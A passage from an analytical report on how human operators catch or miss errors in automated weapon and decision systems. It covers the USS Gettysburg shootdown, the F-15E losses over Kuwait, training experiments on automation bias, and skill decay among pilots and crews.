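Even the improved operator makes the total slightly worse, with 6 errors instead of 5. Whether that operator is worth having depends on what each kind of error costs. Let *p* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *h* the share of those that the operator catches, and *f* the share of right recommendations that the operator rejects. If a wrong engagement costs *W* and a mistaken override costs *R*, the operator does more good than harm when

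*p* × *h* × *W* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *R*.

If a wrong engagement and a mistaken override are equally bad, the numbers above require *f* to be below about 0.4 percent. If a wrong engagement is ten times as bad, the limit rises to about 4 percent. At the original 5 percent, a wrong engagement would have to be more than 12 times as bad.

The consequences of wrongly refusing to fire depend on the situation. A crew that refuses to fire at a lone, slow aircraft that turns out to be hostile may be able to fire a minute later, but if it refuses to fire at a ballistic missile, the warhead lands. An equally skilled operator could therefore be a valuable safeguard in the first case and a liability in the second.

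Training should teach crews quick checks to make before they reject a recommendation, such as asking another ship what its radar shows. If a check confirmed nine in ten of the correct recommendations that operators doubted, and never confirmed a wrong one, it would cut the 50 mistaken overrides to 5, even if operators' skill did not otherwise improve. But checking takes time, which a crew facing a fast missile may not have.

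Exercises need to include many correct recommendations from the system. A course in which half the scenarios contain a fault teaches operators to expect faults, and examiners who score only the faults will miss cases where operators override a correct recommendation. An examiner would have to see operators accept about 600 correct recommendations without rejecting any to be 95 percent confident that the true rate of mistaken overrides is under 0.5 percent.

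The same arithmetic applies to alarms. If a warning light caught 80 percent of errors but also lit up for 5 percent of good recommendations, only 7 percent of its warnings would be correct, and crews would soon stop looking at the light.

This assumes that errors occur at random, but in practice they cluster, which gives a well-informed crew a large advantage. Suppose all 5 wrong recommendations are among 50 made while the system's IFF equipment is faulty. An operator who knows about the fault can check only those 50 and accept the rest. At the original rates of 80 and 5 percent, that operator would still stop 4 errors but would reject only about 2 right recommendations. To achieve this, the operator only has to know that the equipment is faulty and does not have to get better at judging tracks.

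### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

In the early hours of December 22, 2024, local time, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American jets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and destroyed one of them. The crew did not know that their system was wrong. Gettysburg carries the Aegis system, whose operators supposedly learn to doubt their equipment. The Navy released a redacted 152-page investigation of the incident in December 2025.

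USS Gettysburg's problems began well before the night it shot down a Navy F/A-18. The ship commanded air defense for the Truman's strike group, the warships that sail with the carrier, but it had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. It rejoined the others in the Red Sea on December 18 and took no part in planning the air strikes that the Truman launched three days later against the Houthis, Yemeni rebels who had been attacking ships there. An official told investigators that the strike group's earlier joint training consisted of moving "down the list", with no chance to repeat what did not work.

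Two systems that could have identified the jets had been failing for weeks: IFF and Link 16, a data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions. The ship's IFF display intermittently showed out-of-date replies, failed to show replies to the most modern kind of query, or failed to match them with tracks from other sensors. On the night of the strikes, Link 16 went down for about three hours and came back about two hours before the shooting.

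The Houthis answered the strikes with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected. Commanders reassigned some returning strike jets to defend the ships. This surprised Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, so much that he called his superiors to voice concern. The ship's helicopter was landing, so the crew had to reduce the main radar's coverage until shortly before the engagement. A radar plane overhead was also having radar trouble.

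Around the same time, a new watch took over in the combat information center, where the crew directs combat. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know the IFF was malfunctioning. Several sailors told investigators that it often failed. The crew also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. Two jets that should have appeared as friendly appeared as unknown, and the crew took them for cruise missiles.

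An example with invented figures shows why crews needed to know about the fault. Suppose friendly aircraft answer a working IFF query 98 percent of the time and enemy missiles never answer. A missing reply is then 50 times as likely to come from a missile as from a friend, and a crew is right to take it very seriously. If the equipment cannot show replies at all, a missing reply tells the crew nothing, yet the screen looks the same as it would if the equipment worked. The 1991 Navy manual's advice to assume an enemy when time is short and no correct reply arrives is reasonable when the equipment works, but when it doesn't, following that advice can lead a crew to shoot down a friendly aircraft.

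Between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. Greenwich time, Gettysburg fired two SM-2 missiles, according to Air Force Times. The crew of the first jet, an F/A-18F that had been refueling other aircraft, watched the missile turn toward them and ejected just before it hit. Rescuers recovered both. The crew of the second jet accelerated and stayed ready to eject, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind them. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

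The strike group's staff had a chance to intervene. At 11:25 its lawyer noticed that tracks the ships had been treating as missiles now had the blue symbol for friendly forces. A voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes, the battle watch captain, the officer running the staff's watch, gave no order to cease fire or break off an engagement. The investigation also found that the admiral commanding the group should have stopped the shot at the second jet. Both launches came within about a minute, so an order might have come too late to stop that shot. But five minutes was ample time to protect the third jet, which was still in danger.

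### Who or what failed

Hodges decided to fire the missiles, so there was no automatic engagement for anyone to stop. The failure was in how people judged the information from Aegis, so the case belongs with semi-automatic mode and the experiments on bad advice. The released report is heavily redacted, and press accounts of it do not make clear whether a computer or a sailor first classified the jets as missiles.

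Investigators called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" and said that he had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain awareness. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports that people throughout the chain of command missed warning signs, failed to voice concerns and relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. The Navy replaced Hodges in early 2025, though reports differ on whether this was a punishment or the end of a normal two-year tour.

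Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that the investigation also found that sailors across the strike group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". They had failed to provide "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague or superior is about to make a mistake. Hawley's complaint about hindsight in the Patriot case also applies here, since the information was spread across several ships. Still, the finding is more than hindsight, because a sailor who knew that the IFF was down had one of the decisive facts and could have passed it on in a sentence.

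U.S. Fleet Forces Command's official summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shootdown to a lack of integrated training, forceful backup and cohesion, and does not mention the equipment. Anyone who read only this summary would conclude that the remedy was training. But Navy officers who briefed reporters acknowledged that the IFF problem affected ships "across the board". The investigation describes people who misjudged bad data, and better data might have prevented the accident even with the same people.

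By December 2025 the Navy had spent more than $55 million on correcting deficiencies in Aegis, including the IFF software, and had started 15 training initiatives across its combat training organization. It has also set up an Office of Warfighting Advantage to feed lessons from accidents into future training. None of the public accounts includes a test of whether crews now recognize degraded IFF more often, or whether they have become quicker to reject tracks that really are missiles. The software fixes should make this fault rarer, but the first-failure effect implies that this rarity will also make the next fault harder to notice.

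In the experiments from the 1990s, automation whose performance visibly varied kept people alert. The performance of Gettysburg's IFF also varied a great deal. But the laboratory volunteers saw every change themselves, whereas the ship's faults were intermittent and the watch had just changed. Investigators wrote of an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted part of the blame, writing that he had failed to assess the total risk that had built up in the strike group and that an accurate assessment would have inspired "a questioning attitude".

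More than 30 American surface warships had taken part in the sustained fighting in the region, so we cannot estimate from one accident how often Aegis crews misjudge a track. But the accident shows that an attentive crew can still fail at the first step of an override. The sailors were watching their screens but did not know that a blank on the screen no longer had its usual meaning.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait, March 2026

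The Navy took almost a year to publish its account of the USS Gettysburg incident, and the first official statement mentioned only the jet that was hit. Early reports of such accidents are an unreliable basis for conclusions about machines or people. The clearest recent example is the loss of three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait.

The jets went down on March 2, 2026, during Iranian attacks with aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected and survived. CENTCOM, the US command responsible for the Middle East, said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot the jets down by mistake and that the cause was under investigation.

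Many people took this to mean ground-launched missiles. Kuwait operates Patriot, and the parallel with 2003 was obvious. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* discussed Patriot's software, but noted that an F-15 looks very different from a ballistic missile on military sensors and that it was unclear why the software would confuse them.

The explanation changed within about a day. TWZ relayed a Wall Street Journal report, which cited three people familiar with the initial accounts, that a Kuwaiti fighter had shot the jets down. TWZ could not confirm the report but thought the damage to one of the aircraft was consistent with it. Ryan writes in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* that the pilot may have launched three missiles as Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. CENTCOM declined to comment. Its original statement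 had not specified whether the weapons came from the ground or the air.

Later accounts did not settle the matter. Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) stated as fact in May that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 was responsible. Valduga (2026) wrote in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* in September that public information still did not fully explain how the Kuwaitis had misidentified the aircraft. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on October 5, cites only CENTCOM's March report of friendly fire. On December 6, with no final finding yet public, the Associated Press was still attributing the losses to Kuwaiti air defenses.

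If the later reports are right, a pilot chose to launch, so the accident is no evidence about Patriot's software or about crews who supervise automatic fire. That alone would not make it a purely human error, because fighter pilots also depend on radar, IFF and directions from controllers, any of which could have misled this one. Until investigators publish what the pilot saw and heard, the case is not evidence for or against the view that operators notice faulty systems.

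The same caution applies to the American F-16 that went down near the Strait of Hormuz on December 4, 2026, after which its pilot ejected safely. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) reports that CENTCOM's preliminary assessment blamed "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", though it was unclear whether anything had hit the jet directly. The Pentagon's chief spokesman then announced that "Incorrect Targeting" would replace "friendly fire" as the official term, according to *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026). The new term does not distinguish a sensor that mislabeled the jet from a person who misread a correct label, and the full investigation had only just begun.

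## Does training improve how operators handle errors?

Training can make people better at catching a machine's errors, but in the experiments that tested this most directly, people improved mainly on the kind of error they had practiced with. Few of the experiments involved soldiers, and most did not count how often trained people rejected a machine that was right.

Armed forces can prepare operators for errors in four main ways:

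- Instructors can tell operators about a system's limits, such as how often it is wrong and in which conditions. An operator who knows that a sensor performs badly in heavy rain can doubt it on rainy days and rely on it otherwise.
- They can let operators experience failures in a simulator. People easily forget a warning, but someone whom a machine has already caught out has a reason to keep watching it.
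- They can teach operators to cross-check, which means comparing the machine's answer with specific evidence from elsewhere before acting on it.
- They can train crew members to challenge one another, so that a second person may catch what the first overlooked.

Scheff, Phillips and colleagues (2023) interviewed more than two dozen Navy and Marine pilots for *Lessons Learned from Aviators to Support Advanced Teaming and Training*. They report that pilots may learn a new system from a slide presentation and then go straight to using it in live flight.

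### Practicing on a machine that fails

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, compared warning people that an automated aid can fail with letting them experience its failures. Engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system, and the researchers analyzed the results of 23 of them. When something broke, the aid raised an alarm, named the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check the diagnosis against tank levels, gas flows and a graph of the past four minutes. Each reading appeared only when a student clicked on it and vanished after ten seconds, so the researchers knew what each student had looked at.

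All the students spent a four-hour session learning to find and repair faults by hand. On another day they learned to use the aid, and the researchers warned everyone that it might fail and told them to cross-check it. For half the students, the aid worked perfectly during training. For the others, it raised no alarm for two of the ten faults, and the experimenter made sure afterward that they knew about both.

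The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid handled most of them correctly, but it missed the 10th and 13th and misdiagnosed the 14th. The table shows how many students in each group made an error.

| Failure during the test | Warning only | Warning plus practice with missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| First fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Second fault the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
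| Wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

The students who had practiced with missed faults were far more likely to notice the first one in the test. While no alarm was showing, they looked at about 19 readings a minute, compared with about 14 in the other group. But they checked the aid's diagnoses no more thoroughly than the other students, and were just as likely to follow the wrong one. Every diagnosis in their training had been correct, so it had given them no reason to doubt the aid's diagnoses.

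The same laboratory had earlier tried the reverse, planting wrong diagnoses in the training. Bahner and colleagues reported that these students later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had received only a warning, but did not look at the readings any more often when the aid reported no fault. In both experiments, people became more careful about the function they had seen fail but trusted the other one as much as before.

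Bahner and colleagues consider this desirable in one respect, because someone with calibrated trust should be able to doubt a machine's diagnoses and still rely on its alarms. To prevent both kinds of error, they recommend that training include failures of every function, which is easy with a two-function aid but much harder with an air-defense system that can fail in ways nobody has thought of.

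Another experiment tested people a week after training, which is closer to military life. Its 45 participants trained for three and a half hours with an aid that worked perfectly, missed faults or misdiagnosed them. In the three-hour test, everyone faced both kinds of failure. People who had trained with the aid that missed faults were very prone to accept a wrong diagnosis. Wrong diagnoses also led to many more errors than missed faults did. The groups trusted the aid to different degrees after training, but these differences disappeared during the test.

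These experiments were small. In the first, the percentages correspond to about 8 of 10 students and 2 of 11, so one student could change a result by nine or ten points. The difference at the first missed fault is still large enough to take seriously. It disappeared once all the students had seen the aid fail, which fits the first-failure effect. Planted failures may therefore help mostly with the first real failure, which would be a considerable benefit for a weapon crew.

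The results cast some doubt on Hawley's training program, which relies on crews coping with surprises they have not rehearsed. They do not refute it, because the students practiced for hours with one or two kinds of failure, whereas Hawley wants months of practice with many kinds. It is still unknown whether such variety produces a general ability to recognize errors.

It is also unclear whether practice with failures leads to more mistaken overrides. The spacecraft experiment counted missed faults and wrong repairs, but not correct diagnoses that students rejected, so a student who had become suspicious of everything would have scored well. Such excessive suspicion is a real danger, because Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that experiencing a failure changes behavior more than experiencing correct performance.

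### Telling people how reliable a system is

The general warning in the spacecraft experiment did little good, since four in five of the students who received only that warning missed the first silent fault. More precise information can work better. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) describes Canadian defense research that found this with a combat identification aid. A device on a soldier's rifle sends a laser query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet answers it. If no answer comes, the target may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder is not working.

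Three of the project's researchers, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, asked whether people would rely on such an aid appropriately if they knew how reliable it was. To measure appropriate reliance, they used signal detection theory to calculate how ready to shoot a person should be, given the share of targets that were hostile, the aid's reliability and how serious each kind of error was. They compared this with how ready each participant was.

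Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that shooting a friend and sparing an enemy are equally bad, and that a figure who does not answer is an enemy two times in three. The odds that the figure is hostile are then two to one, so a soldier should hold fire only if what he sees favors a friend by more than two to one. With a better aid, a figure who does not answer might be an enemy four times in five, and the soldier would need visual evidence stronger than four to one to justify holding fire. A soldier who demands four-to-one evidence while using the poorer aid is relying on it too much.

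The participants had difficulty estimating the aid's reliability on their own. They trusted it if they believed it was accurate, whether or not it was. When the researchers told them its true reliability, their trust and reliance became appropriate. This is better evidence about over-correction than the spacecraft experiment provides, because the measure accounts for both friends shot and enemies spared.

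The information helped people decide how much weight to give the aid, which is different from getting better at telling friends from enemies. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers put the reliability information on the display. Participants did become better at telling friends from enemies when a symbol faded as the aid became less reliable. They also relied on the aid more appropriately when one symbol showed both its answer and its reliability than when the display showed them separately.

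A display also has an advantage over classroom training because it can be designed to update when conditions change. The laboratory researchers knew the aid's true reliability because they had set it, but in war it may change within an hour and nobody may know the new figure. A sailor on USS Gettysburg who had learned in school how often IFF works would have been badly misled on the night it was failing.

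Briefings can also make people more likely to shoot. In another experiment from the Canadian project, 28 reservists patrolled a simulated village and decided whether each soldier they met was a friend, a neutral or an enemy. Before some rounds, they read that there was a general threat in the area. They then mistook friends and neutrals for enemies slightly more often, though the effect was marginal, and did not get significantly better at identifying real enemies. An officer's warning of an imminent attack may therefore undo some of the caution a crew learned in training.

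Instruction also doesn't help people who ignore it. In their 2024 study of automation bias, Kahn and colleagues describe how Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 because the cars' controls might not prevent drivers from misusing an automated steering feature. Tesla sent out new software with more alerts and a written summary that drivers could choose to read, but it required no training or test. Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards for users' understanding of a system. Weapon crews would need a standard that tests whether soldiers can apply what they know about a system's limits, since soldiers could memorize those limits and still accept a wrong track.

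### Checking the machine and challenging each other

The spacecraft experiment offers some support for teaching people to cross-check. Students who caught the wrong diagnosis had looked at 89 percent of the relevant readings during earlier faults, compared with 49 percent for those who followed it. But the researchers did not assign anyone to check more thoroughly, so the careful students may simply have been better at the task in other ways.

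Checking the readings was also not always enough. About one in five of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to disprove it, but they failed at the second step of an override, working out what is wrong. A checklist can get an operator to query an aircraft's IFF or ask another ship for its radar picture, but the operator still has to know which answers would count against the computer's label.

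Crew training is supposed to give a second person the chance to catch an error. If two people each caught 80 percent of wrong recommendations, and their mistakes were independent, together they would catch 96 percent. But two people who are looking at the same display and have heard the same briefing will probably miss some of the same errors. A second person can also add mistaken overrides. If each wrongly rejects 5 percent of correct recommendations and either can stop an engagement, the pair would reject almost 10 percent of them. Crews would do better to treat a challenge as a reason for a quick check than as a veto.

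The Navy blamed the Gettysburg shootdown partly on a lack of "forceful backup", but none of the experiments described here trained crews to challenge one another and then measured the results. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a research review, gives reason to doubt that such training would work. It concludes that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals and experts as well as novices, that simple practice cannot overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias.

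"Prevent" is a demanding standard. In the spacecraft experiment, practice left one error unchanged but cut another from 80 to 18 percent, which is a large improvement. The review's conclusion about experts may also be too broad. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared studies that had found automation bias with four that had not. Those four had all tested experts on tasks that matched their real work. Many of the others had used people recruited online, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the answer.

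If so, laboratory results may exaggerate how readily a soldier would follow a bad recommendation. But the earlier experiment with air traffic controllers showed that expertise does not fully protect against this.

### When a little knowledge makes people overconfident

Basic education about AI may make some people rely on it too much. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. Afterward, they answered questions about their knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it.

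People with the least background in AI were slightly prone to reject its advice. Those with a little more tended to rely on it too much, and this leveled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

This is a warning for armed forces that plan to teach basic AI literacy to very large numbers of people, as the White House ordered in 2026. A short introduction could turn cautious beginners into overconfident ones. However, Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already differed in background and probably in other ways too. They didn't train anyone, so nobody knows whether a person who took a course would follow the same pattern.

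The far end of the curve is also weak evidence about real expertise. Only 25 of the 9,000 respondents answered the survey's AI knowledge questions correctly. The measure of background gave more weight to familiarity and experience, which people could score on by hearing about AI from friends or using everyday applications. Spending months with one weapon and learning how it fails is a very different kind of experience.

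### The West Point cadets

Horowitz and Kahn had surveyed the public partly because they saw no reason to expect military personnel to do this task differently. In May 2025, they and a colleague gave the same task to cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets with 702 members of the original sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

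Participants learned to identify aircraft by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. They practiced on five pictures with feedback, then had 7 or 10 seconds to judge each of ten more. The advice they received was randomly right or wrong. The main comparison covers only the five easier pictures, where participants could see enough to check the advice themselves.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
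|---|---|---|
| Trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Rejected correct advice, as the study counted it | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |

Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians. They did so in 3.9 percent of all trials with AI advice, compared with 9.0 percent for civilians, but those totals include trials in which the advice was right. In a statistical model of the trials with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians. These rates are more useful for judging an operator, and they show that cadets still accepted about one wrong recommendation in 12, on pictures they could have checked themselves.

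The two groups apparently rejected correct advice about equally often. Kahn and colleagues infer that whatever protected cadets from wrong advice did not make them more willing to take correct advice. But the figures are hard to interpret. Half of the recommendations should have been correct, so the cadets would have received about 258 correct ones. If they really rejected 229 of those, they turned down nearly nine in ten.

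The more likely explanation is how the researchers counted. They defined following advice as switching to it. If a cadet identified an aircraft correctly and then received matching advice, there was no answer to switch, and the researchers apparently counted the cadet as rejecting correct advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own first answer. The nearly equal percentages therefore do not establish that cadets and civilians were equally averse to good advice, and the study does not settle whether military education affects mistaken overrides.

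### Did training make the difference?

Kahn and colleagues compared a group that had attended West Point with one that had not. They did not train anyone for the study, and they write that they cannot definitively prove that training caused the difference between the groups. Defense One nevertheless headlined its report on the study *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026).

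West Point selects its students, so cadets may have differed from the civilians before they arrived there. The cadets were more likely to be men (72 percent versus 43 percent) and to have studied science or engineering (59 percent versus 36 percent). They also came from one country, while the civilians came from nine. Fewer than half of the cadets the course director invited completed the survey, which earned them a tiny amount of course credit, and those interested in AI may have been more willing to take part.

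The difference in practice scores matters most. The civilians scored 52 percent, barely better than guessing between two possible answers. People who are guessing lose nothing by taking advice, so some civilians may have switched their answers because they could not do the task, not because they trusted AI too much. The cadets may have resisted wrong advice because they were better at recognizing aircraft.

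The cadets' advantage remains after the statistical model adjusts for practice scores, sex, age, trust in AI and AI background. But a practice score based on five pictures is a rough measure of skill, so the adjustment may have removed only part of the effect of skill. On the other hand, a civilian whose first answer was already wrong could not switch to the wrong answer, so the researchers' way of counting errors may understate the gap between the groups among people who started out right.

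Kahn and colleagues surveyed the civilians in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. They argue that recognizing an aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology, and that the average person would still know little about AI. But by their own theory, a small increase in knowledge can make people rely on AI more. Civilians surveyed in 2025 might have done better or worse than the 2022 sample.

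AI background made no significant difference to errors in the model. If education about AI explained the result, one might expect people with more background to make fewer errors. Education could still be the explanation, because the model tests for a steady rise or fall and could miss a curve that goes up and then down. But something else about West Point might be responsible, such as general training in making decisions under pressure or the cadets' expectation that they will one day use such tools in combat.

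The experiment also covered only part of an operator's job. Participants could follow bad advice, but they could not make an omission error because the survey gave them no chance to act on a problem the AI had failed to report. The spacecraft experiment showed that people can get better at avoiding one of these errors without getting better at avoiding the other, so the cadets' result does not show how they would supervise a weapon in automatic mode.

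Horowitz told Defense One that the study suggests training to reduce automation bias "could be effective", and that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". Both remarks are reasonable. West Point could properly test whether training reduces automation bias by randomly choosing which cadets take its AI instruction first, then giving all the cadets the same task before the rest take the instruction.

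### Tests with serving soldiers and pilots

In the most useful test, researchers would give serving operators different training, plant errors in a realistic exercise and score how the operators respond. As of December 2026, very few such tests are public, and none seem to be from 2025 or 2026. In May 2026, Kahn and colleagues wrote that evidence on how militaries actually interact with AI is limited. Armed forces may run such exercises without publishing the scores.

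Researchers have occasionally tested soldiers with deliberately unreliable aids. In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, 12 military police soldiers took part in live-fire scenarios with a rifle-mounted identification aid that was 100 percent reliable in some conditions and 60 percent reliable in others. The soldiers also wore goggles that let through different amounts of light. Both the goggles and the aid's reliability significantly affected the results. The experiment shows that introducing faults deliberately is practical even with live ammunition, but all the soldiers had the same training, so it cannot show whether training improves how soldiers handle errors.

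Comparisons of soldiers with civilians have the same problem as the West Point study. *Leading the Convoy* had 29 members of special operations forces and 126 students choose a convoy route when a human adviser and an automated tool disagreed. The soldiers averaged 38 years old and the students 19, so even a large difference between the groups could have come from age and experience rather than military training.

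Interviews with pilots by Scheff and colleagues offer some indirect evidence about mistaken overrides. When automation behaved unexpectedly, pilots sometimes took back control quickly, and often learned later that they had not understood how the system worked. With practice, they came to know its limits and trusted it again. Several said that only continual training could build this trust, and that such training did not happen often. One pilot said that people will often switch off equipment that gives many false alarms in certain environments.

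These are recollections and not measurements, but they suggest that deeper knowledge of a system can reduce unnecessary interventions as well as missed errors.

Nobody has published a convincing test, perhaps partly because it would require so many decisions. Suppose a new course reduced the share of wrong recommendations that operators follow from 18 to 8 percent, about the gap between the civilians and the cadets. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this, researchers would need roughly 175 wrong recommendations in each group, even if every decision were independent. If only one recommendation in 20 were wrong, so that crews did not learn to expect errors, each group would have to judge about 3,500 recommendations in total. A single exercise is unlikely to produce that many, but researchers could collect them over months of ordinary training in simulators that record every decision.

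## Do operators keep the skills they need to take over?

Skills fade without practice, and the reasoning an operator needs to judge a machine seems to fade sooner than the manual skills needed to run it. But lack of practice is only one reason an operator may fail to take over. A Patriot officer who cannot tell whether a track is real may have learned to classify tracks by hand at school and since forgotten how, or may never have learned because the computer was already doing the job. The officer may also know how but, after ten hours at a quiet screen, no longer remember which friendly flights are due.

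Forgetting a skill and never learning it are both forms of deskilling, but they call for different training. Operators who have forgotten a skill need refresher practice, while those who never learned it need a longer initial course. Hawley and colleagues recommend that operators learn to do the job by hand before they learn to run the automation. An officer who has lost track of the situation needs a shorter watch, a better handover briefing or a more active part in the work.

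### How fast unused skills fade

Armed forces have long studied forgetting because they train people for events that may never happen. According to MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), soldiers must stay prepared for some tasks they may never perform outside training.

The best-known summary of the evidence, by Arthur and colleagues (1998), combined 178 results and found that after a period without practice, people performed on average 0.95 standard deviations worse than at the end of their training. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) lists these results by the length of the gap. The average loss was 1.01 standard deviations after one to seven days, 0.65 after one to three months, and 1.27 after more than a year. A longer gap does not restore a skill, so the studies in each group probably tested different tasks. The figure for more than a year also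 comes from only three results, so an armed force could not use it to decide how often crews should requalify.

Arthur's team had included tasks that depend partly on factual knowledge. When Tatel repeated the analysis with only physical tasks from the same period, accuracy fell by 0.13 standard deviations in the first week but by 2.51 after more than a year.

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) covers newer research on physical skills as well, with 1,344 results from 457 reports. Accuracy fell by about 0.08 standard deviations for each month without practice. At that rate, an average trainee's accuracy would fall within a year to about the 17th percentile of the group's accuracy just after training. People lost half of the accuracy they had gained in training after about 6.5 months, and half of the speed after about 13 months. An operator could therefore still feel quick at the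 console while making more mistakes.

These averages come mostly from short gaps. In Tatel's version of the analysis, only 14 of 493 gaps lasted more than a year. Tatel also excluded tests in which people only had to recognize or describe something. The figures therefore apply best to giving the right command, which is the last step of an override. They provide little evidence about whether an operator can still work out what is wrong.

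Tatel also cites research closer to a weapon crew's situation. Henik and colleagues found in 1999 that soldiers' knowledge of tasks such as operating a tank's missile launcher declined without practice, and that simple refresher exercises often failed to restore it. People also learn first aid and basic life support for emergencies and seldom use them. In one study of these skills, only 5 percent of medical students could pass an assessment two years after certification. Neither study covers drone, air-defense or ship crews, whose skills may fade at different rates.

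### Hand skills and reasoning skills in airline pilots

Most studies of forgetting test people who have stopped doing a task. But a weapon operator works every day beside a machine that does the task, much like an airline pilot. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots through about five hours of tests, mostly in a NASA simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying. A copilot working with the researchers carried out the pilots' orders but gave no advice.

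The pilots' hand skills were mostly intact. While approaching the airport area, they strayed from 4 of 48 assigned speeds with the autopilot on and 7 of 48 when flying by hand without the flight director, a display that shows how to move the controls. The difference was not statistically significant, even though only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practiced flying this way.

The pilots did much worse at navigating without the flight management computer, which normally follows the route for them. Only one finished without a significant error. Four failed to descend to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart, and three went below the published minimum for the approach. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the radio navigation equipment correctly, so they had not forgotten which controls to use. Their mistakes came from losing track of where the plane was and what had to happen next.

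The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the system that would have warned the pilots. The table shows how many of the 16 pilots did each thing.

| | Faulty altimeter | Faulty heading indicator | False airspeed on all displays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that something was wrong | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Checked other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| Diagnosed the problem | 13 | 9 | 15 |
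| Left the assigned altitude or heading, or nearly stalled | 12 | 6 | 15 |

Almost every pilot noticed the problem, which is the first step of an override, but many then failed to deal with it. When an altimeter failed, five pilots did not check the working one still in the cockpit, and all five left their assigned altitude. Nearly all the pilots diagnosed the false airspeed, but half of the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times.

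Pilots who said they practiced with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's refresher courses did no better than pilots who reported no such practice. Casner and colleagues suggest that such courses may cover only a few familiar failures. This fits the spacecraft experiment by Bahner and colleagues, in which practice helped people mainly with the kind of failure they had practiced.

About every two minutes, Casner and colleagues asked the pilots what they were thinking about. With the flight management computer on, the pilots' thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent without it. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). The researchers think that whether pilots keep their reasoning skills may depend on whether they actively follow what the automation does. But pilots who are easily distracted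 might also navigate badly for other reasons.

Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, so they could not measure how much skill anyone had lost. All 16 said they had once had considerable training in radio navigation, so forgetting is a more likely explanation than never having learned. A 1971 experiment supports this explanation. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments, kept them from flying for four months, then tested them again. Their hand skills held up surprisingly well, but their memory for procedures and other reasoning skills had deteriorated significantly.

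The cockpit computers in these studies followed fixed rules. AI that interprets images or proposes targets takes over more of the reasoning, so its users could lose more skill, but the pilots' results can't be used to estimate how much. The Senate committee's 2026 defense bill would have the Pentagon study this among troops.

### Losing track of the situation

People can also take over badly when their skills are intact. In *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris had people do a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from human experts. When the system failed, people who were less aware of the situation took longer to decide what to do. The амount of control they had kept while the system was working strongly influenced how much awareness they lost.

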